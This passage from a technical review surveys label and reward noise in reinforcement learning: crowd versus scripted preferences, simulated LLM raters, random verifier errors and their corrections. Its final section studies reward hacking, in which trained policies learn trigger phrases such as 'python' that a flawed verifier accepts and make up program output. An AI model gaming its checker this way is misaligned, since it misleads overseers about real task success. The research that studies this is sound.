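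Kim's raters were robotics experts, but Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, recruited about 100 crowd workers with no experience in the field. They showed the workers five expert judgements with explanations, and discarded labels whose accuracy fell below a threshold on pairs that experts had also judged. On one driving task, these steps raised the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%. The results therefore apply to carefully filtered crowd labels, which may be much better than raw ones.

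In most environments, crowd labels were competitive with scripted ones, but the outcome depended heavily on the rest of the method. On nine walking, hopping and running data sets, one policy-training algorithm averaged 73.7 with scripted labels and 73.3 with crowd labels. Another averaged 74.8 with scripted labels but 51.9 with crowd labels. When Yuan's team kept that second algorithm and replaced the step-by-step reward model with a transformer, crowd labels did better than scripted ones, scoring 71.8 against 63.3.

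Yuan and colleagues also collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games. Crowd labels did at least as well as scripted ones in all five, though the differences were negligible in three. In Qbert, policies scored about 11,300 with crowd labels and 8,200 with scripted ones. In Breakout, they scored 33.5 and 3. People had done worse in both games in the earlier studies. But a policy trained directly on Breakout's game score reached 80, which suggests that the gap there came more from the scripted labels failing than from the crowd doing unusually well. In three driving scenarios, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted ones and 70% with a hand-designed eight-part reward. The crowd-trained policies drove more cautiously. All these figures are averages of only three runs.

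The most recent comparison comes from Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VOTP, starts from few labelled pairs, ten per task in the main experiments. It uses a pretrained video model to match unlabelled clips with similar labelled ones, then copies the preferences to thousands of new pairs. Luu's team reused the human labels from Kim and colleagues for walking and hopping, and had four people from outside robotics label the robot-arm tasks. VOTP's average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones.

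| Task | No reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half-expert recordings | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, recordings from training | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking, half-expert recordings | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |

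The whole of the average loss comes from the two walking tasks, which lost 24 points between them, while the other five tasks gained about 2 in total. The "no reward" column shows the policy-training algorithm's scores when Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero. On the second walking task it scored 100.7, because half the recordings came from an expert and the algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The policy trained on human labels scored lower than that. Even perfect labels could have added only a few points there, so the task is a poor test of label quality. Kim's three reward models all scored between 108 and 111 on the same recordings with either kind of label, so their similar scores are very weak evidence that the script and people agree.

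The comparison also leaves out a set of hopping recordings on which human labels probably worked better. Scripted labels had been ineffective for this set, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels for it throughout their main experiments. Including it might have narrowed or reversed the average difference.

### Why the results differ

Clip length affects people and scripts differently. A script adds up the reward at each step, so it is as exact for a hundred steps as for one, while people need a moment to work out what is happening. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and they chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length. People also miss small differences. In Qbert, Ibarz's contractors often didn't notice whether the character had covered one tile or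 two, and the reward model trained on their labels didn't distinguish the two cases either. Over 1,000 steps these errors mattered little, and the learned reward followed the game score well.

People and scripts also have different information. The script that rated the flipped robot higher used a formula with no term for whether the robot was on its back, although anyone watching the video could see that it was. In other cases, the script has information that people lack. The standard robot tasks penalise large forces in the joints, which nobody can see in a video. Christiano's team removed that penalty before comparing the two kinds of label, so that people wouldn't be marked down for ignoring it.

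A person's idea of good strategy can help or hurt the learner. Rewarding a step towards the goal gives the learner information before the score changes. This helps unless the policy can keep earning approval for the step without completing the task, as it did with the easy hits in Pong. Scripts based on the final score avoid this risk, but they give no guidance during long stretches when nobody scores.

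Rater mistakes also do much more harm in some tasks than in others. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, so the correct label is a tie. If 95% of pairs are ties, only 340 out of 6,800 comparisons show a real difference. Raters who wrongly pick a winner in 5% of the ties would add 323 false preferences, almost as many as the real ones. In a game where nearly every pair shows a difference, the same 5% error rate would leave about nineteen correct labels for each wrong one.

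### Language models as raters

No script can compute the quality of a written answer, so researchers who want cheap comparisons of text usually get them from another language model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *AlpacaFarm*, which later supplied the gold model for Coste's experiments. They collected comparisons from crowd workers and from simulated raters, trained policies on each with the same methods, and checked whether the results matched.

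To imitate differences between people, they set up 13 simulated raters that used different OpenAI models, prompts and examples, and drew on this pool for each comparison. They then reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of a single person. Without the reversals, the pool agreed with crowd workers about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as the workers agreed with one another. The simulation also ranked the training methods in almost the same order as human labels did. This is a better result for simulation than Kim's, and most users of a simulator care mainly about which method to choose.

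The simulated raters differed more in how training progressed. With human labels, further optimisation against the reward model first raised the policy's win rate (the share of comparisons its answers won) and then lowered it, a pattern called over-optimisation. The pool with reversed labels reproduced this pattern. When Dubois's team used a single GPT-4 prompt instead, the win rate kept rising. A researcher with only those labels would have concluded that it was safe to keep optimising.

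One likely reason is that consistent labels are easier to learn from. Suppose 60% of a rater's labels on some kind of pair favour the better answer and 40% favour the worse one. Reversing a quarter of the labels changes the split to 55% and 45% (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55). This halves the better answer's lead from 20 percentage points to 10, and measuring a lead half the size takes about four times as many labels.

 

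With the same number of comparisons, a reward model trained on the noisier labels is less accurate, and the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors sooner. Clean labels do not necessarily prevent over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues found it even with labels that matched their gold model exactly. The decline might have appeared with GPT-4 labels too if training had continued.

Comparing the full pool with plain GPT-4 compares inconsistent labels with consistent ones. It doesn't show whether the decline came from the variety among the raters or from the random reversals, because the full pool has both. Separating the two effects requires testing a single GPT-4 rater with reversals and the varied pool without them.

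### The majority view and the spread

The agreement rates in such studies can't show whether a model represents a population. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time, more often than people agree with one another, even though it never gives the minority's answer. A model that picked A 70% of the time would match the population's split but agree with a random person only 58% of the time.

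If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If a simulated rater always picks the majority's answer, every label favours A, no finite difference fits best, and training pushes the two scores apart until something else stops it. Randomly reversing some labels prevents this but doesn't reproduce how disagreement varies between pairs. If the experimenter reverses 25% of the simulated rater's labels, every pair shows a 75–25 split, including pairs on which people are unanimous and pairs on which they divide evenly.

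*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how much annotators will disagree. The models had trouble doing so, a weakness that tests against the majority label can hide. RLVR-style reasoning generally improves models' performance, but it made these predictions worse. This is consistent with the training, in which a verifier rewards settling on one answer and gives no credit for predicting disagreement.

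*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with the full distribution of people's answers across a range of surveys and behavioural experiments. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. Few of these questions resemble a comparison of two chatbot replies, so the score may not apply to preference labels. But *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues) found a similar weakness in language-model judges and reward models, which matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters. A language model can therefore represent the majority's view reasonably well while representing the full range of views poorly.

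## Random errors in the reward

Random errors, whose chance depends only on whether the answer is correct, do less harm than you might expect from their number. In the earlier example, where 20% of rewards were flipped, a correct answer had an 80% chance of a reward and a wrong one a 20% chance. Training therefore favoured correct answers on average, even while the policy was still weak and most rewards went to wrong answers.

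### How much of the signal survives

Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong answer earns it with probability *a*. The expected gap between them is

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1 and a coin toss has *J* = 0. If *J* is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, so *J* = 0.7.

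GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.1 that every answer gets. It then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors can also change. Suppose the policy gets half its answers right and the groups are large. Without errors, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 1/0.5 = 2. With errors, the standard deviation is still about 0.5, so the difference falls to about 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, or 70% of its error-free value. That share is only 56% if the policy gets 10% of its answers right, and 47% if it gets 90% right. When nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, the error-free standard deviation is small, which makes the difference in advantages large. Random errors raise the standard deviation in these groups, which reduces the difference further.

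A weaker signal is also harder to distinguish from chance. As with raters' labels, a signal *J* times as strong needs roughly 1/*J*² times as many answers to be distinguished just as clearly, or about twice as many at *J* = 0.7 and 25 times as many at *J* = 0.2.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the weaker signal does over a whole training run. Their model follows a single question and tracks *p*, the chance that the policy answers it wrongly. Correct and wrong answers differ in expected advantage by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Each update shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer by that difference times *p*(1 − *p*), because the policy has to produce both kinds of answer for training to compare them. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in *p*(1 − *p*) a second time:

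$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the step size. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy ends up giving only wrong answers. As long as *J* is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. A question that the policy never gets right stays at *p* = 1 however good the verifier is.

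To test this, Rad's team trained Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They checked each program against unit tests, then flipped the results at set rates. Every run used the same 10,239 problems and groups of eight answers, with no KL penalty. Each figure below is an average of five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training (%) |
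|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The direction changes where the formula predicts. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy policies still behind, so they can't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse was also far faster than the formula predicts. A *J* of −0.1 should push the policy only weakly, yet accuracy fell almost to zero in the time that training with a perfect verifier took to add 8 points. Rad's team suspect that failing policies write longer answers. The software gives zero reward to answers that exceed the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers *J* further.

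The two runs at *J* = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result for the end of training, but that result makes false negatives the more harmful error, because the error rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*² without them and only 1/*t* with them. The formula does fit the experiment if applied to the start of training. For a policy that solves 12.8% of problems, σ is 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so *J*/σ is more than twice as large with false negatives. In groups of eight the ratio is nearer 1.25, because with false negatives about three quarters of the groups contain no reward. The order reverses once the policy solves more than half the problems. The finding that false positives do more harm therefore applies to policies that are mostly wrong, and the evidence for it here is a difference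 of 1.4 points.

### How much noise a policy can take

The most striking evidence that training can tolerate random reward errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0 (*J* = 0.2). The policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. When rewards were flipped for half the questions, the policy did not learn. In the 150 steps shown, the policy trained on at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so it had little chance to memorise the wrong rewards.

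The policy probably learned less mathematics than the rise from 5% suggests. In another group's set-up, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, scores 47.5% on the same test without reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model that scores 5% is probably failing to put its answers in the form the checker expects, and even a very noisy reward can teach it to use that form.

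Other models are much less tolerant. When Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, its accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. They attribute this to weaker reasoning, since Llama also did much worse than Qwen without flips. The formula for *p* describes only the average update, so it does not rule out such a collapse. There is also random variation between groups, and a policy that is seldom right has little signal to counteract it. Rad and colleagues compare this variation to genetic drift, in which a useful trait can vanish from a small population by chance.

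The effect of flipped rewards also depends on which ones flip together. In runs by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and flipped rewards by question because they thought flipping them by answer would add hardly any noise. A group in which every answer is correct shows why individual flips can hurt. If the whole group flips, all rewards are still equal and every advantage is zero. If only one of eight rewards flips, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These false contrasts cancel out over many groups, but they add a lot of variation to each update.

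Under a fixed training budget, even purely random errors can substantially reduce accuracy. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) trained two small models on school-level word problems. At *J* = 0.7, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 65.7% to 59.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. At *J* = 0.1, it fell to 48.4% and 35.0%, respectively. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs did not clip the size of updates, and that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss comes from the set-up.

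The runs also had a KL penalty, which can make part of the loss permanent. El Mansouri and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the chance *c* of a correct answer settles where

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-c_0}{c_0}\,e^{-J/(\beta\sigma)}}$$

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> is the reference policy's accuracy, β is the strength of the penalty, and σ again depends on *c*. Random errors weaken the pull of the reward but not that of the reference policy. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β = 1, accuracy settles at 68% with a perfect verifier and at 51% with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. With β = 0.2, both settle above 99.9%. The penalty can therefore explain a large loss of accuracy only if it is strong, and running out of training steps is often the more likely cause.

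Lv's team also looked for the same tolerance on open-ended requests. They trained reward models that picked the reply people preferred in 85%, 75% and 65% of held-out pairs, then trained a policy on each. GPT-4o judged the results on 200 requests. The policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons and the one from the 65% model by about 25%. With 200 requests, the 4% difference is too small to distinguish from chance. If the reward models' errors were random flips, *J* would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. But a reward model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, and the least accurate model's scores were also bunched closely together. Lv's team could not separate the effect of the bunching from that of the errors.

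### Correcting for a known error rate

An experimenter who knows *a* and *b* can undo the shrinkage. The corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - a}{J}$$

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one. These averages match the true rewards, but individual rewards vary more. The reward for a correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 0 under a perfect verifier. At *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, the two values become 6 and −4, and the standard deviation rises to 5.

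*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the backward correction. It has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any rescaling. A group with rewards 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14 has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3-0.6B, where accuracy was 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. When they divided instead by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, accuracy rose to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% of a run with error-free rewards.

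Most of the experiments used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction improved accuracy in all ten pairs of runs with artificial errors, by 0.7 to 15.5 points. Other experiments used two existing reward models for mathematics, with error rates estimated from questions with known answers. One rarely accepted wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. With this reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

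It is less clear why the correction helps. In this variant, subtracting the mean removes *a*, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which a change of settings could also do. In three of the Llama runs, the corrected policy beat the one trained without errors by up to 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction has a regularising effect, but the penalty may also have been too strong in the error-free run. Multiplying the error-free run's advantages by the same factor would distinguish between these explanations.

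Cai's team also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, *b*. It gives an accepted answer a weight of *b* and a rejected one a weight of *b* − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer's average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one's is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −*J*. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and since probabilities add up to one, correct answers become more likely. The correction doesn't divide by *J*, so the weights stay small even when the verifier is poor.

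To estimate *b* during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers, a step they call an appeal. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the small model overturns one of six sampled rejections. Applying that rate to all 60 rejections gives about 10 false negatives, so *b* is about 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. They tested the method on four models, using real checkers instead of artificial errors, and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

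| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, even though they restore rewards to some correct answers, so the gain seems to come from the weights rather than better labels. The weights equal the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − *b*, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected update. With purely random errors, the expected update from uncorrected rewards already points in the right direction. But both of Cai's corrections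 skip the division by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. A run with uncorrected rewards and no division would show how much of the gain comes from skipping it.

Neither correction needs exact error rates. In tests by Cai's team with true rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the backward correction still worked when the rates were underestimated but did worse when they were overestimated, because it then divided by too small a number. The forward correction's performance hardly changed. Both corrections assume random errors, though, and Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even with the right error rates.

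### Flipped comparisons

The same algebra applies when people compare two answers. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, a true preference *P* appears in the data as

$$\tilde{P} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

If each label flips with probability ε, the verifier's formula applies with *a* = *b* = ε, so *J* = 1 − 2ε. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% of labels flip. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of labels favour A, and the fitted Bradley–Terry score gap falls from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(68/32) = 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

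The shrinkage is less even than with a verifier. With 20% of labels flipped, a 55% preference keeps 60% of its score gap, an 80% preference keeps 54%, and a 99% preference keeps only 29%, because no answer can win more than 80% of the labels. The flipped data therefore no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each of those true gaps is 1.39, and the true gap between A and C is 2.77. After flips, comparing A with C directly gives a gap of 1.18, while adding the A–B and B–C gaps gives 1.51. The fitted scores are a compromise between these two values, and a policy trained on them will undervalue the answers that people clearly prefer.

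A developer who knows ε can correct for this in two ways. One is to include the flips in the reward model's predictions, much as Christiano and colleagues did for careless answers. If the model predicts 0.2 + 0.6*P* and sees 68% of labels for A, it recovers *P* = 0.8 and the full gap of 1.39. The other is to correct the loss, the penalty that training minimises. El Mansouri and colleagues take their reward correction from work by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) on classifiers, which shows how to do this for any loss when the flip rates are known. Let *d* be the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser, and let ℓ(*d*) = ln(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) be the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The corrected loss is

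$$\hat{\ell}(d) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the label as given, minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. When labels favour A 68% of the time, the average weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, as in clean data. But most pairs in a preference data set have only one label, and for such a pair the corrected loss falls without limit as *d* grows. A network large enough to memorise pairs can therefore push their scores apart indefinitely. Including the flips in the predictions avoids this, because the loss then never falls below 0.22.

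Both versions depend on a good estimate of ε, and overestimating it causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true rate is 20%, a developer who assumes 10% gets a gap of 0.97, and one who assumes 30% gets 2.94, more than twice the true value.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, asked how much flipping is harmless when nothing is done to correct it. They studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the policy is to give it than the reference policy is. They measured failure as the share of new comparisons that the trained policy ranks wrongly.

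In their model, prompts fall into two clusters, and the right response in one cluster is the wrong one in the other. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster holds together, *N* is the number of comparisons, and *k* and *c* are constants. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - k\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}$$

then, with high probability, the share of mistakes is at most *c* exp(−*D*γ²/(5(2 + γ))), where *D* is the dimension of the network's internal representation of a prompt. The flip rate does not appear in this second bound. Below the threshold, flips do not weaken the guarantee at all, and with more data the threshold moves towards 50%.

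The amount of data needed depends on γ. With *k* = 1 for illustration, tolerating 25% flips takes about 1,000 comparisons if γ = 1 and about 80,000 if γ = 0.1. Random flips should therefore matter little for preferences that are easy to tell apart and much more for subtle ones. Im and Li checked the assumptions about clusters on single-word responses to statements that a model would either endorse or reject. Comparisons between two long replies are much messier. The theorem also covers only a limited number of training steps and assumes that human errors are random.

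### Why random rewards improve some Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, even though a policy should learn nothing at *J* = 0. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

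Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the reward stops raising it further. A word with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increase. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare words, so the policy drifts towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which apparently helps it solve problems.

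M. Wu and colleagues instead suspect contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If they are right, a random reward could improve the score just by making the model more likely to recall memorised answers.

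P. Chen and colleagues argue that the bias from clipping is too small to have this effect, and that strong models from any family can gain from random rewards. Rad also finds that clipping has a negligible effect on the average update, at least for small steps. But contamination can't easily explain gains in models that have not seen the test. The three groups used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. More than one explanation may be right, since clipping could push a contaminated model towards its memorised answers.

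Random rewards do not help every Qwen model. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv's team flipped the reward on half of the questions, and Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Rad's programming problems at *J* = 0. A reward that ignores correctness can still work well on these models. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Its MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 70.2%, less than 2 points below the run with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. The model then began to write answers too long to finish.

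This changes how to read evidence that training tolerates reward errors. Suppose a noisy reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points and a clean one raises it by 29.1. The noisy reward seems to keep 86% of the benefit. But if random rewards alone add 21.4 points, the clean reward itself contributes only 7.7 points, and the noisy reward keeps 3.6 of them, or 47%. Distinguishing between these two readings requires a random-reward run.

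The problem affects most of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. The derivation of *J* doesn't depend on the model, and Rad's results on either side of zero are hard to explain by memorisation, because a small change in the error rates determined whether accuracy rose or collapsed. But the claim that a policy can tolerate 40% flips has much weaker support outside the Qwen family, because the same paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B failed at 30%.

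## Errors a model can learn to exploit

A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers at random will still accept 2% of them at the end of training, whatever the policy has learned. The rate of a systematic error, however, depends on what the policy writes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts every answer that contains the word "python", and 2% of the policy's wrong answers contain it before training. Its false-positive rate is also 2%, so measuring that rate before training would not distinguish it from the random verifier. But the policy can learn to use the word in every answer, which raises the rate to 100%.

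### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues added both kinds of error to an exact verifier for sums of three to six terms. The sums came from Reasoning Gym, a library of tasks that a program can generate and check. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, both base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. They set the difficulty so that each policy answered about 20% of sums correctly before training and about 90% after training with the unmodified verifier. After 500 training steps, they tested each policy on 500 new sums.

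| Error in the verifier | Qwen correct (%) | OLMo correct (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal learning |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
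| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the clean run. When the verifier rejected a common way of formatting formulas, the policies stopped using it and then learned normally. Egashira's team also tried a much harsher rule that rejected every correct answer written in English. This initially excluded nearly all correct answers but still only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. Training discourages whatever causes false negatives, so their rate tends to fall. But the policy needs a way to get correct answers accepted. If a verifier rejected every answer to one type of question, the policy would learn nothing from those questions.

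When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the policy finished 13.5 points below the clean run. Training ended at 500 steps, so we can't tell whether the policy would have caught up, and "delay" may understate the effect of this random error.

In a plateau, the true reward rises and then levels off below what it could have reached. The verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups then had equal rewards, so the policy had little left to learn from. Rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy learned to open with the word and then work through the sum, mostly correctly, but it had no incentive to become more accurate.

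The plateaus may also reflect less learning than the table suggests. The untrained Qwen model gets 20.6% of sums right under the sampling settings used in training, but 53.3% when it samples its words less randomly. Much of the "Certainly" policy's rise to 64.3% could have come just from becoming less random.

In a collapse, the true reward falls while the verifier's reward keeps rising. When the trigger was the word "python", the policies wrote a short program and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum whose correct answer is 79.637. Once most answers look like this, a correct attempt to work out the sum without code earns the same reward as the code answers, and a wrong attempt earns less. In a group with three code answers and one failed attempt, the attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each code answer gets +0.58, so training discourages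 the policy from doing the sum at all.

### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words that guarantee a reward, so the difference must lie in the answers that tend to contain them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and *A\*<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage that answer *i* would get from the exact verifier. Suppose a question has four answers and the first two are correct, so the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If "Certainly" appears in the first three, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If "python" appears only in the fourth, its conditional advantage is −1. A word that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0. In practice, the average covers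 answers to many questions.

To test whether this number predicts the outcome, Egashira's team sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They then trained one policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
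|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases correlated with correct answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because ordinary learning makes them more common anyway. For phrases correlated with wrong answers, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. The policy trained with "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions, which contain those words, instead of answering. The policy trained with "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned almost normally.

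Those two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but the one that was about twice as frequent led to a complete collapse, while the other was harmless. If each question gets four answers and a phrase appears in each independently, a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in 42% of groups and one with a frequency of 5.9% appears in 22%. The verifier can therefore reinforce the rarer phrase in about half as many groups before correct answers replace it.

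Measuring conditional advantage before training requires an exact verifier, which developers don't have on the tasks where they most need a warning. They could instead estimate it from a sample of answers that people have checked, but only if they already suspect what the trigger is.

### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

When a verifier accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer, its errors cluster around that answer. Egashira's team halved the accepted range and placed it entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The team attributes this to the one-sided range pushing the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

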